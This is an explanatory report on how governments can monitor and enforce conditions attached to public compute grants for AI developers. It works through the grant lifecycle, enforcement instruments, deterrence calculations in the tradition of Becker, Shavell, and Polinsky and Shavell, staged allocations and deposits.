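# Monitoring and enforcing conditions on AI developers after state-provided compute has been used

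## Why conditions are hard to enforce once compute has been used

A compute grant is computing time that a state gives an AI developer free or below market price. Governments make these grants because training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and private companies own most of them. Some states give out time on supercomputers they run, while others pay for vouchers that developers spend with commercial cloud companies. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, calls all of this "public compute". One risk it describes is value capture, where the public pays for the machines and a private company keeps what they produce.

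A state can guard against value capture by attaching a condition to a compute grant, meaning a promise the developer makes about its later conduct. The developer might promise to publish its model, to let inspectors test it, or to stay in the country. Davies and Vipra recommend that governments explore such conditions but found the mechanisms for them "underdeveloped". Much of the difficulty arises because the state provides all the compute within months, while the developer fulfils much of its promise over the following years.

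### What the developer takes away

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. After training, the weights are a set of files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on new input, which is called inference. Compute grants are usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one graphics processing unit, the type of chip most developers train on, for one hour. Sovereign AI, a British government programme for AI start-ups, offers up to 1 million GPU-hours per company, enough to run 1,000 chips for about six weeks.

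These steps need very different amounts of compute. Training is the most compute-intensive part of development, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Later improvements, such as further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically need much less. Running a single copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while the largest training clusters contain tens of thousands. So the state provides the compute that the developer would find hardest to buy elsewhere, and the developer can do much of the later work without the state's compute.

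Serving a model to millions of people is an exception, because it takes a great deal of compute. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference makes up 90 per cent of its workload. But a developer can rent that capacity commercially from a company that has no part in the compute grant.

### One compute grant, from application to later versions

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition with a single winner, is an example of this sequence. The European Commission launched it in February 2026 with the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries pool their supercomputers. According to *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), an announcement by the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca, a private company under EU control had to lead each bid. The model had to have at least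 400 billion parameters (roughly, weights), comply with the EU's AI Act, and have open weights.

The state has the most leverage to set terms at the application stage, when applicants want compute and have not yet received any. In Britain, UKRI, the national research funder, checks whether a project is in scope, whether access would add value and whether anyone has raised concerns about compliance. It then sends a formal offer letter with the award's terms and conditions. If the letter omits a condition, the state will struggle to add it later, when the developer no longer needs to agree.

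The next stage is allocation. On 19 June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of the undertaking's computing capacity for one year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The state still has strong control at this stage, since whoever possesses the chips can shut a user out, if necessary by disconnecting the machine. It can also release the hours in parts. For one of its schemes, UKRI withholds the full award until the developer has shown that its intended use is feasible, and it treats the first month as a trial for applicants who have not used the machines before. This staged allocation tests feasibility, not whether the developer is keeping its promises.

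The state loses leverage as training proceeds, because it can no longer withhold the GPU-hours that the developer has used. Threatening to stop the job still has force at the halfway point, because a half-trained model is usually worth much less than a finished one. By the last week of training, the state has little compute left to withhold. A developer with enough money can escape the threat earlier by copying the partly trained weights and finishing the run on rented chips.

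The state also cannot learn everything about a training run by hosting it. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a computing centre can probably work out what type of job a customer is running and how much compute it uses. Without direct access to the customer's code and data, the centre cannot currently verify which data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A developer could therefore break a condition about training data at a public computing centre without the operator noticing.

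HPC Vega's *EuroHPC Access*, the user instructions for one EuroHPC machine, describes the ordinary routine for closing a project. A month before the end, the user gets a notice to back up its data. Once the project ends, the user can run no more jobs and has at most one month to move its data off the machine. A final report is due within three months, and failure to submit it may disqualify any member of the research group from future applications. When a model developer follows this routine, the weights leave with the rest of the data, and the main thing the computing centre can still withhold is the next compute grant.

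The next step is release, if the developer has promised it. The Commission says that EUROPA's model will be openly available, which anyone will be able to check by trying to download it. How enforceable such a promise is depends a good deal on its wording. In an earlier competition, four start-ups shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours. CORDIS, the Commission's research information service, wrote that the winners "will have to" release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. The operators of LUMI, one of the two supercomputers involved, wrote that they "are expected to". An expectation is a much weaker basis for a claim than an obligation, and under either wording a winner could keep its weights private and publish a paper.

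The state is least able to enforce its conditions once later versions of a model appear, which may well be when the model earns the most. A developer can make a new model, called a derivative, from an earlier one by further training, merging, compression or learning from its outputs. It can do this work on other machines, so the computing centre has no record of it. A condition applies to the derivative only if the original contract covered derivatives, and the state would then have to show that the new model descends from the old one. Meanwhile, another company, called a successor, may have bought the developer, its assets or its models.

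### Why the state cannot take the compute back

Once a developer has used a GPU-hour, it has nothing to hand back, and the state can no longer give that hour to anyone else. By contrast, if a government helps to pay for a factory and the company breaks its promises, the government can repossess the factory and sell it, provided it secured that right in advance. If the government pays a cash grant in instalments, it can stop paying.

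That loss can be real because demand for free compute is high. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for a total of over 67 million GPU-hours.

The model weights remain after the compute has been used, but the state can't repossess them as it could a building, because a developer that hands over a copy can keep another. If the state orders deletion instead, it has to make sure no copy remains anywhere. Sastry and colleagues write that a chip's owner can exclude others from using it, whereas trained models, like data and algorithms, are easy to share and hard to control. They cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

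The state can ask for money instead. It then has to set an amount, but EuroHPC JU provides access under its calls free of charge, so there is no invoice to base the amount on and no unpaid balance to withhold. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* describes free access for small and medium-sized AI companies and pay-per-use access for other industrial users, so a contract could value the hours at the commercial rate. But the state would then be an ordinary creditor of a company that may have spent its cash or moved abroad. And if the model turned out well, the price of the compute may be a small part of what the developer gained by breaking the conditions.

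### Conditions that finish and conditions that run on

Some conditions can be checked once, around the end of training. The others run for years, and the state has to keep looking.

| Condition | How long it lasts | What the state has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver a report | Until a fixed date | Whether the report arrived and is complete |
| Hand over the weights | Until delivery | Whether the files work and are the final version |
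| Publish the weights | From release onwards, and for later versions if the contract covers them | Whether the files stay available, and whether a better version exists in private |
| Allow inspection | Years | Whether inspectors saw everything relevant |
| Restrict uses | As long as anyone runs the model | Who is running copies, and for what |
| Stay in the country | Years | Where the staff, the ownership and the weights really are |
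| Share revenue | Years | How much income came from this model and its derivatives |

A forbidden use of a model may leave no trace that the state can see, whereas a missing report is obvious the day after the deadline. Sastry and colleagues point out that a single copy of a model runs on relatively little compute, which makes it extremely difficult to detect which computers are running it.

Conditions can also work against each other, as when a state requires a developer both to publish a model's weights and to strictly limit how the model is used. Publication is fairly easy to check and nobody can undo it, so the public keeps the benefit even if the developer later stops cooperating. But once anyone can download the model, the developer has lost most of its power to restrict how people use it.

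### The instruments

States have several ways to back up a condition:

- A clawback is a right to recover money, equity or rights already given, triggered by a breach.
- A contract penalty is a sum, fixed in advance, that the developer owes if it breaks a condition.
- Withholding future allocations means refusing more compute to a developer that broke its word, and a staged allocation applies the same pressure within a single compute grant.
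- A deposit consists of money, shares or compute credits that a third party holds and that the developer forfeits on breach.
- An audit right is a contractual or legal power to inspect records, staff, premises or models.
- A certification is a signed statement to the government that the developer has met its conditions, and the law may punish a false one.
- A workload log is the computing centre's record of which jobs ran, for whom, on which chips and for how long.
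- An attestation is a statement, signed by a chip's built-in key, about the software that the chip is running.
- A training record is evidence that particular weights came from a particular run on particular data.
- Custody is an arrangement in which a public body holds the weights and controls who may run or copy them.

The contract can also extend a condition to derivative and successor models, so that the other instruments can still apply after the first version.

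### What any instrument needs

Enforcement works only if someone notices the breach, the state can prove it, the sanction outweighs what the developer gained, and the state is willing and able to impose that sanction. If any of these is missing, compliance depends on the developer's goodwill.

All four can hold for HPC Vega's final report. The computing centre knows the due date, so it notices when a report is late, and the missing report is good evidence of the breach. Writing a report takes little effort compared with the loss of future access, at least for a group that plans to apply again. Rejecting an application is a routine administrative act.

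A promise to share revenue from later versions is much harder to enforce. Sastry and colleagues point out that authorities can penalise a violation only if they know it occurred. Even if a former employee tells the ministry that a new commercial product grew out of the subsidised model, the ministry still has to prove the connection, and the developer probably holds most of the evidence. Whether the sanction deters developers depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the size of the penalty. A start-up may also be judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay because the penalty exceeds its assets.

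A government may be unwilling to enforce its conditions, because it often gives compute to companies that it hopes will become national successes. The Commission presented EUROPA's selection as a sign that Europe has the talent and infrastructure to build advanced AI. If it had to punish the only winner of its own competition, it would damage a project that it had publicly vouched for, and officials might prefer to renegotiate quietly. A government may also be unable to enforce its conditions. Davies and Vipra note that many of the relevant powers belong to research funders, universities and regulators, not to the people who run the public compute programme.

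### The hard case: a developer that did not need the compute

A well-resourced developer is one that could have trained the model without the compute grant. A developer's outside option is the compute it can obtain without the state, such as commercial cloud or its own data centres. Sastry and colleagues name Meta, Google and Amazon as companies large enough to own their compute, while most AI developers rent it. Heim and colleagues write that some leading AI firms run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the largest cloud companies.

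Several enforcement instruments are weaker against a developer that can easily get compute elsewhere. If the state refuses the next compute grant, the developer buys the hours from another provider and loses only the discount. If it does its later training in its own data centre, the state's workload logs cover only the first version of the model. It can also afford a long legal dispute. A financial penalty is easier to collect from such a developer, because it has the money to pay. A start-up may have no money for a penalty but fear losing its next allocation, so an instrument that works well on one kind of developer may have very little effect on the other.

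Even rich companies cannot always get compute elsewhere quickly. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues described companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waiting months or years for large orders of compute. When chips are that scarce, a state that can supply them immediately gains leverage from the threat to withhold them. That leverage weakens again when supply catches up with demand.

The state's selection rules affect which kind of developer it deals with. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge asked for a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters, which is a sensible test of competence but also favours companies that have already found a lot of compute. The British applications seem to come from start-ups with fewer alternatives. But people ask for more of something when it is free, and the 67 million GPU-hours requested don't show how many applicants would otherwise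 have paid for their own.

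## Theory: how large and how likely a penalty must be

A developer deciding whether to break a condition weighs what it would gain against the chance and size of a sanction. The gain might be revenue from a model it had promised to publish, or the trouble it saves by turning inspectors away. The economist Gary Becker combined these elements into one calculation in a 1968 essay on crime, which he meant to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and traffic offences.

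### The deterrence condition

In Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of that essay, a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a developer, call the gain from a breach B, the sanction F, and the chance that the state catches and sanctions it p. With probability p the developer ends up with B − F, and otherwise it keeps B. On average it ends up with B − pF. A developer that cares only about this average has nothing to gain from a breach if

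p × F ≥ B, or equivalently F ≥ B / p.

If the state catches and sanctions one breach in four, the sanction has to be at least four times the gain.

Becker wrote that a government could cut offences "almost at will" by raising p close to 1 and setting the punishment above the gain. But inspectors and courts are expensive, and raising F costs much less. For an offender who cares only about the average loss, a 3 per cent chance of losing $1 billion is as bad as a 30 per cent chance of losing $100 million, and the state saves most of its inspection budget by choosing the larger penalty.

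Offenders may not respond to the expected penalty alone. Becker cites statistical studies of serious crime in the United States in which offences usually fell more when conviction became likelier than when punishment became harsher by the same percentage. He took this as a sign that offenders like risk. Founders who bet a whole company on one model may like risk too, and if so, a small chance of a ruinous penalty will deter them less than the formula suggests.

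### Companies that cannot pay

Rare, enormous penalties also fail if the company can't pay them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000. That person will behave as if the liability were $30,000, the most they can lose. The effective F is therefore the smaller of the sanction on paper and what the state can collect. Shavell was writing about how much care people take to avoid accidents, but the same limit applies to a deliberate breach.

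Being hard to catch and being unable to pay are separate problems. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists long used the terms for them as synonyms. Better monitoring helps the state catch a developer that breaks its conditions, but it doesn't help the state collect a penalty from a developer that has no money.

How many AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the liability. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) used financial data from mid-2025 to consider whether leading AI companies could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion. He thought it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay, but entirely plausible that many start-ups could not. A creditor would struggle to turn the start-ups' assets into cash, because most were intangible, such as algorithms and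 know-how, and the companies' staff could leave.

### A $20 million compute grant

Suppose a state gives two developers compute worth $20 million each, and p is 0.3. One is a start-up that has $30 million in assets and would gain $40 million by breaking a condition. The other is a large developer that would gain $500 million.

A clause that requires repayment of the grant costs either of them 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million in expectation, which is far below both gains. Tripling the repayment, as American law does with damages for false claims on the government, raises the expected cost to $18 million, which is still too little.

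The start-up's sanction would have to be $40 million / 0.3, or about $133 million, which is more than four times what it owns. The large developer's would have to be $500 million / 0.3, or about $1.67 billion. The large developer may well be able to pay that, but it is 83 times the value of the grant and far more than any repayment clause requires.

The start-up is a little easier to deter if the state can also seize the gain. It would then have $70 million to lose, and a 30 per cent chance of being caught and sanctioned would give it an expected loss of $21 million, about half of the $40 million it stands to gain. To deter it, the state would need to catch and sanction 57 per cent of breaches. If the start-up has already spent the gain or moved it abroad, only the original $30 million is left to seize, and even certain detection would not deter a $40 million breach.

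These sums are meant to make the breach unprofitable, a stricter goal than economists often recommend. In Polinsky and Shavell's survey *law, public enforcement of* (2008), the best fine at a given level of detection is the harm divided by p, so that people offend only when they gain more than others lose. If the harm were just the $20 million of compute, that fine would be about $67 million, and the large developer would breach and risk paying it. By the survey's reasoning, that would be a good outcome. But a state that gave compute in return for access by safety inspectors has lost the inspections, and the price of the GPU-hours is a poor measure of what those inspections were worth. If the state wants the developer to comply, it has to base the penalty on the developer's gain.

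### How likely is detection?

The 0.3 is an assumption, but *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) arrives at a similar number for ordinary corporate fraud. The study uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. About a fifth of large listed American companies had been Andersen's clients, and the collapse gave new auditors, journalists and investors strong reasons to search them for misconduct. The study compares how often frauds that began before the scandal surfaced at these companies and at others. Its best estimate is that a third of frauds come to light in normal times (95 per cent interval: 24 to 45 per cent). This estimate is an upper bound, because even the intense search presumably missed some frauds.

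Fewer outsiders study the accounts of a privately owned AI developer than those of a listed company. Detection is also only one part of p, the probability that a breach is sanctioned. If the state detects a third of breaches, can prove two-thirds of those and imposes a sanction in half of the proven cases, p falls to one in nine. The sanctions needed then rise to $360 million for the start-up and $4.5 billion for the large developer.

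Moving p in the other direction gives the following figures:

| Chance of detection and sanction | Expected cost of repaying the grant | Sanction needed: start-up | Sanction needed: large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 million | $400 million | $5 billion |
| 30% | $6 million | $133 million | $1.67 billion |
| 60% | $12 million | $67 million | $833 million |
| 90% | $18 million | $44 million | $556 million |
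| 100% | $20 million | $40 million | $500 million |

Doubling p halves the sanction needed, so better detection is very valuable when the penalty is hard to increase. But even with perfect detection, the repayment clause wouldn't deter either developer, because it can cost them at most $20 million and both gain more than that by breaking the conditions.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the opposite case with India's penalties for failing to protect personal data. It assumes that compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, and damage to reputation adds 1 billion. With a 15 per cent chance of incurring both losses, the expected loss is 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying. Complying would cost less than the expected loss at any chance above 2.9 per cent, so the regulator's main task is to catch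 enough offenders. A state that relies on repayment of a compute grant has to correct the size of the sanction first.

The example also gives both developers the same p, though larger breaches are often easier to notice. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a company that copies a rival's AI model by training on its outputs, and assumes that the chance of detection rises with the amount copied. Under that assumption, some finite penalty always deters the copying completely. Similarly, a developer that breaks a non-commercial condition by selling to millions of customers is more likely to be caught than one that uses the model quietly in its own research. The quiet breach may still be worth a lot to the developer, and the state can rely little on a higher chance of detection to deter it.

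### Sanctions tied to revenue

The state rarely knows B, the developer's gain from a breach, when it writes the contract, but it can set the sanction as a share of the revenue the developer earns through the breach. That share must be at least m / p, where m is the profit margin on that revenue and p is the probability that the sanction is imposed. With a margin of 20 per cent and p at 0.3, the minimum is two-thirds of the revenue.

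At that margin, the large developer's $500 million gain implies $2.5 billion in revenue, and two-thirds of that revenue is the same $1.67 billion as before. A sanction set as a share of this revenue grows with the breach, and nobody has to forecast the gain. A share of the whole company's revenue is even easier to calculate, because the state does not have to work out which product came from which model. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1.67 billion is about 8 per cent.

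This helps deter the large developer but does much less to deter the start-up. A young company may gain a higher valuation but very little revenue, or may have spent the revenue by the time the state wins its case. The developer also has a reason to under-report its revenue. Polinsky and Shavell's rule for people who hide wealth is that the fine for lying should equal the original fine divided by the chance of an audit. If the state audited half of all revenue reports, the fine for a false one would have to be $3.3 billion. Courts may refuse to enforce contractual penalties near this size. Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that English law strikes down penalties out of all proportion to the interest they protect.

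### Sanctions other than money

Becker's formula also covers punishments other than fines, once they have a monetary equivalent. The equivalent of a prison sentence, for example, is the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value he or she places on freedom.

For a company, the closest parallel is losing a right, such as permission to sell the model to public bodies or in a particular market. The state can withdraw a right even from a company that has no cash. But to deter the large developer, the right would have to be worth $1.67 billion to it, and few governments grant anything that valuable alongside $20 million of compute. Access to a big national market might be worth that much, but taking it away would probably require legislation as well as a contract.

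Withdrawing a right can also stop the harmful conduct directly, which Polinsky and Shavell call incapacitation. They note that the optimal amount of incapacitation doesn't depend on p, the probability of catching an offender, because it works by restraining offenders the state has already caught rather than by deterring them beforehand. Incapacitation works less well on a developer that can run copies of its model weights in another country.

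Public disgrace is another possible penalty. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), written when the EU's data-protection regulation was still a proposal, argues that some companies fear naming and shaming more than a fine, while others hardly mind it. A developer that sells to hospitals and ministries probably fears it more than a fine.

Officers can usually be deterred by a smaller penalty than the company, because they receive only part of its gain. If an executive of the large developer would personally receive 1 per cent of the $500 million, a personal sanction equivalent to about $17 million would be enough, compared with $1.67 billion for the company. The start-up's founder is harder to deter. With a 40 per cent stake, the founder would gain $16 million, and the sanction would have to be equivalent to about $53 million, which for most people means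 prison or a long ban from running companies.

Polinsky and Shavell would fine offenders until their money runs out and only then imprison them, because imprisonment is costly for society. They do see a case for jailing employees even when the employer can pay the whole fine, because the employer can punish its staff only financially. Companies can insure their executives against claims. Dyck and colleagues note that such insurance does not cover executives convicted in court, and that all the alleged frauds they studied were settled before a verdict. A threat of personal liability may therefore lead to a quick settlement from company funds that leaves the executive largely unpunished.

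The state can also make the start-up's parent company or shareholders liable, a remedy Shavell discusses. This helps if they have assets and can control what the company does. An investor who had guaranteed $133 million would have good reason to watch the start-up closely. Compulsory insurance, another of Shavell's remedies, can backfire if the insurer cannot observe the company's behaviour, because the company then has less to lose from carelessness. Insurers also seem unlikely to cover deliberate breaches.

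### Honest mistakes and missing applicants

Heavy penalties may also punish developers that did nothing wrong, or deter them from applying for compute. In a later lecture, Becker himself said the state should consider the likelihood of punishing the innocent.

Wrong verdicts are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence. Suppose 0.3 is now the chance that the state investigates a developer, and that investigators clear 20 per cent of the guilty and condemn 10 per cent of the innocent. A developer that breaches then has a 0.24 chance of being sanctioned, and one that complies has a 0.03 chance. Complying therefore lowers the chance of a sanction by only 0.21, so the large developer's sanction has to rise from $1.67 billion to about $2.4 billion to deter a breach.

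At that level an honest large developer can expect to lose 0.03 × $2.4 billion, or about $71 million, by accepting compute worth $20 million, so it would be foolish to apply. The grant would be worth taking only if investigators wrongly condemned no more than about 3 per cent of the innocent developers they investigated. An honest start-up can lose only its $30 million, so its expected loss is $0.9 million and it would probably still apply, unless the small chance of ruin frightens its founders. The penalties needed to control a well-resourced developer are therefore the most likely to drive it away, while companies that could never pay them have less reason not to apply.

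Requiring applicants to hold enough money to pay the penalty can keep out parties with few assets whose participation would be worthwhile, as Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. A $133 million threshold would exclude the start-up in the example and probably most of the companies that compute grants are meant to help.

One response is to put more effort into detection and less into severity. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) analyses an organisation that screens people who may cheat, and assumes that the harm from a false accusation grows faster than the punishment. Under those assumptions, a larger gain from cheating calls for more detection but does not change the best level of punishment. This result holds only if the punishment is at least as large as the gain. A $133 million sanction would not deter a breach that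 gains the developer $500 million, even if the state caught every breach, so the large developer must also face a larger sanction.

### Graduated sanctions

Another response is to start with a small sanction and increase it if the developer doesn't correct the violation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces air-pollution law this way, and *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the effect of this escalation.

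The working-paper version by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) describes a Texas oil refinery with a record of minor violations. In 2011 a wrongly closed valve caused a leak, and the regulator classed the refinery as a high priority violator. When the refinery had another minor release in 2012, the regulator fined it twice as much as it otherwise would have. The regulator kept up the pressure until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control, and returned it to normal scrutiny in 2013. The average plant found the classification itself as burdensome as a fine of $10,900 per quarter.

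In a simple model in the appendix by Blundell and colleagues, escalation can be better than a flat fine. When an inspector finds a violation, fining the plant at once cannot undo it. If the regulator instead threatens a fine next period unless the plant invests in a repair, the plant has the same reason to invest, and in the model no plant ends up paying the fine. A plant that made an honest mistake bears only the cost of the repair.

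The economists used over 2.3 million quarterly observations of individual plants to estimate what investments, fines and inspections cost them, and then simulated a system without escalation. In the simulation, pollution damage rose by 164 per cent when total fines were held constant, and fines had to rise by 519 per cent to keep damage constant. These effects are large, but they come from a simulation rather than an actual change in policy.

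A compute grant could work similarly. A developer that filed a late report would get a notice and a deadline, and one that ignored the notice would face a growing penalty. The privacy text on behavioural targeting supports giving information and help to companies that break the rules out of ignorance, and using credible threats against those that break them knowingly.

But the simple model assumes that violations happen by chance. A developer that breaches on purpose could continue until the first warning, then comply and keep what it had earned. The EPA partly avoids this by including the economic benefit of the violation in its fines, and a compute contract could do the same. Escalation also works only if the regulator gets a second chance to punish the violator, as it does with a refinery, which stays where it is. If a developer secretly sells its weights to a buyer abroad, a warning achieves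 nothing, so the full sanction has to apply the first time.

The state should still avoid punishing every breach at the maximum. If the penalty for refusing one inspection is the same as for selling the weights, a developer that has already refused an inspection faces no further penalty for selling. Polinsky and Shavell use the term marginal deterrence for the effect of punishing worse breaches more heavily. They also recommend a lower sanction for offenders who report themselves, set just below the expected fine. The large developer would then pay slightly under $500 million with certainty instead of facing a 30 per cent chance of paying $1.67 billion. Deterrence hardly changes, and the state saves the cost of an investigation. The start-up would report itself only if the charge were below $9 million, its expected loss from staying silent (0.3 × $30 million).

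### What the model leaves out

The calculations assume that a start-up has only its current assets to lose. Trout argues that this misses much of what drives AI companies, and draws on work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric about firms' wish to survive. Owners who lose a company in bankruptcy also lose its future profits. If those profits were worth more than about $103 million to the start-up's owners, the threat of bankruptcy would deter the $40 million breach. But the wish to survive can also encourage a breach, because a company that expects to run out of money anyway has little to fear from a penalty, and the breach may keep it in business.

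Competition also raises the penalty needed for deterrence. Trout describes an industry racing for market share, and he doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. A developer that believes a few months' lead will decide the market may put B far above any estimate the state would make. It also gets that lead well before it pays any sanction. If the case takes five years and the developer discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, the $1.67 billion penalty must rise to about $2.7 billion to have the same effect.

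Companies may also expect the government to rescue them. Trout notes that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail, and the same doubt applies to a penalty that would bankrupt a national AI champion. If managers assume that the ministry will settle for a tenth of the penalty, they will use that smaller amount as F in their calculation.

Deterrence likewise depends on the value of p that managers believe. Polinsky and Shavell point out that offenders may take time to notice when enforcement improves, which makes the improvement less worthwhile. A state that has just hired more inspectors may see little change in behaviour until developers hear about the first cases.

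## Theory: future compute allocations and deposits as leverage

A state can also punish a breach by refusing the developer any more compute. This doesn't require winning a lawsuit or finding money to seize, so it can hurt a start-up that could never pay a large fine. But it works only on a developer that wants more compute from the state.

Economists call an arrangement that rests on this kind of threat a self-enforcing agreement. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, describes parties who each decide alone whether to continue. A party stops if it gains more by stopping now than it expects to gain by continuing. No outsider rules on violations or imposes penalties.

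### What a developer loses when the state cuts it off

Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) applies this idea to a firm whose customers can't judge quality before they buy. The firm can sell poor goods as good ones once, and then every customer leaves. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, the firm earns nothing extra by staying honest, so it cheats. Customers therefore have to pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money", to give the firm enough future profit to deter it from cheating.

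In a compute grant, the premium is the amount by which the state's offer beats the developer's outside option. Call its yearly value S, and let δ be the weight the developer puts on next year compared with this year. Losing S every year from next year onwards costs the developer δS + δ²S + δ³S and so on, which adds up to S × δ/(1 − δ). If p is the chance that the state notices a breach and refuses further compute, a one-time breach worth B doesn't pay as long as

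B ≤ p × S × δ/(1 − δ).

Suppose both developers in the $20 million example could expect a similar grant every year, and δ is 0.8. The future grants are then worth $80 million. The threat of losing them is worth $24 million if p is 0.3 and $48 million if p is 0.6. The start-up would gain $40 million from its breach, so the threat deters it only if p is at least 0.5. The large developer would gain $500 million, so even certain refusal would not deter it.

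| Weight on next year (δ) | Threat at p = 0.3 | Threat at p = 0.6 | Threat at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $6 million | $12 million | $20 million |
| 0.8 | $24 million | $48 million | $80 million |
| 0.9 | $54 million | $108 million | $180 million |

A developer would have a δ of 0.8 if it discounted money at 10 per cent a year and saw a 12 per cent chance each year that the scheme would close or that its own need for the compute would end. A founder with six months of cash left probably cares much less about next year, so the threat of withholding future compute loses most of its effect.

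Refusal is more useful when combined with financial sanctions. If the start-up could lose its $30 million in assets, the $40 million gain and $80 million of future compute, it would have $150 million at stake. A 30 per cent chance of losing all of that is an expected loss of $45 million, which is enough to deter the breach. Neither sanction alone would deter it at that probability. To deter the large developer, the state would have to raise S to about $417 million a year.

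In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) derive a similar condition for companies that rely on informal promises. The temptation to break the agreement must not exceed 1/r times the yearly surplus from continuing it, where r is the interest rate and 1/r equals δ/(1 − δ). They measure that surplus relative to the best fallback. In their model, even a mediocre market can make a better long-term relationship impossible, because anyone who breaks the agreement can go back to the market. Likewise, a commercial cloud that is slower or more expensive than the state's supercomputer may still be good enough to remove most of the threat of losing future allocations.

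Baker and colleagues add up both sides' temptations to break the agreement, so the state's temptation counts too. Once a developer has published its weights, for example, a ministry might give the next year's compute to someone else. Developers that expect this will value the promise of future compute at less than S.

Unlike a penalty clause, an informal agreement can rest on things both parties can see but couldn't prove in court. If the state didn't need proof, the p of one in nine calculated earlier would rise to one in six. But the threat would still be worth only $13 million, and a public body that turns applicants away on suspicion alone may be sued.

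Klein and Leffler also assume that every customer hears about the cheating and that the firm can't return under a new name. To make these assumptions true, a state would need to share its records with other public funders and check whether the people behind a new applicant had run a company that broke its conditions. Otherwise a developer could break the conditions and apply to another computing centre.

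### The last allocation

Suppose a state announces five yearly allocations, after which the scheme will close. Once a developer has received the fifth, it has no further compute to lose, so a state that gives compute only in return for compliance has no reason to provide the fifth. The fourth then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each earlier allocation. Klein and Leffler reach this result for a firm whose final year of business everyone knows in advance, and no premium, however high, prevents it.

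A fixed end weakens the threat even if real officials and founders do not reason that far back. With p at 0.6 and five allocations left, the threat is worth $32 million instead of $48 million, which is too little to deter the start-up. With one allocation left, it is worth less than $10 million.

The threat of losing future business can still work, according to Klein and Leffler, if nobody can name a date by which the firm will certainly have closed. Some firms will still cheat shortly before they close, but customers can do well on average. A state could try to copy this by keeping a scheme open without announcing a final round, though public budgets usually run for fixed terms. The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge offers a single prize of one year's compute, so the winner has no second round to lose unless it hopes for access through other calls.

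A developer may also know privately that it won't apply again, perhaps because it is about to sign a deal with a cloud company. The state would then be relying on the threat of withholding future compute when that threat no longer deters the developer.

### Releasing compute in parts

A staged allocation gives the developer something to lose within a single compute grant. If the state releases $20 million of compute in four equal parts, the computing centre holds the unused hours, and the contract lists what the developer must do to get each part. It might have to document its training data before the second part and let inspectors test the partly trained model before the third. Preferably, someone other than the official who chose the project should decide whether the developer has done enough, because that official has a reason to overlook problems.

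The compute at stake shrinks from $15 million after the first part to nothing after the last, so staging works best for conditions the state can check during training. To secure a promise about the years after release, the state has to hold back compute the developer will want in those years, for example to train the next version.

*The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) studies a principal who can commit to the current deal and an agent who can walk away from it. After a finite number of dates, every efficient sequence of deals reaches the terms that are best for the agent. This suggests starting with small compute allocations and increasing them, because a large allocation in year four gives the developer a reason to comply in years one to three. But a start-up may need most of its compute at the outset, because it can't train a large model on a small fraction of the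 hours.

Staging also gives officials power they could abuse. A developer halfway through training badly needs the next release, so a ministry could demand something the contract doesn't mention, such as new jobs in a particular region. The contract can limit this by setting a deadline for the decision and releasing the hours automatically if the reviewer hasn't found a breach by then.

### Deposits

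A deposit can stay at stake after the last allocation, so it still gives the developer a reason to comply when everyone knows no more compute is coming. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, calls such pledges hostages, after the people rulers once handed over to secure an agreement. He sees them as a way to support an exchange, unlike the threats rivals make to gain an advantage.

*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) models a producer that buys specialised equipment to fill an order and can't recover the cost if the customer cancels. If the customer posts a deposit equal to that cost, and the producer receives all of it on cancellation, the customer cancels only when cancelling is best for the two of them together. The customer also gets a lower price in return for the deposit.

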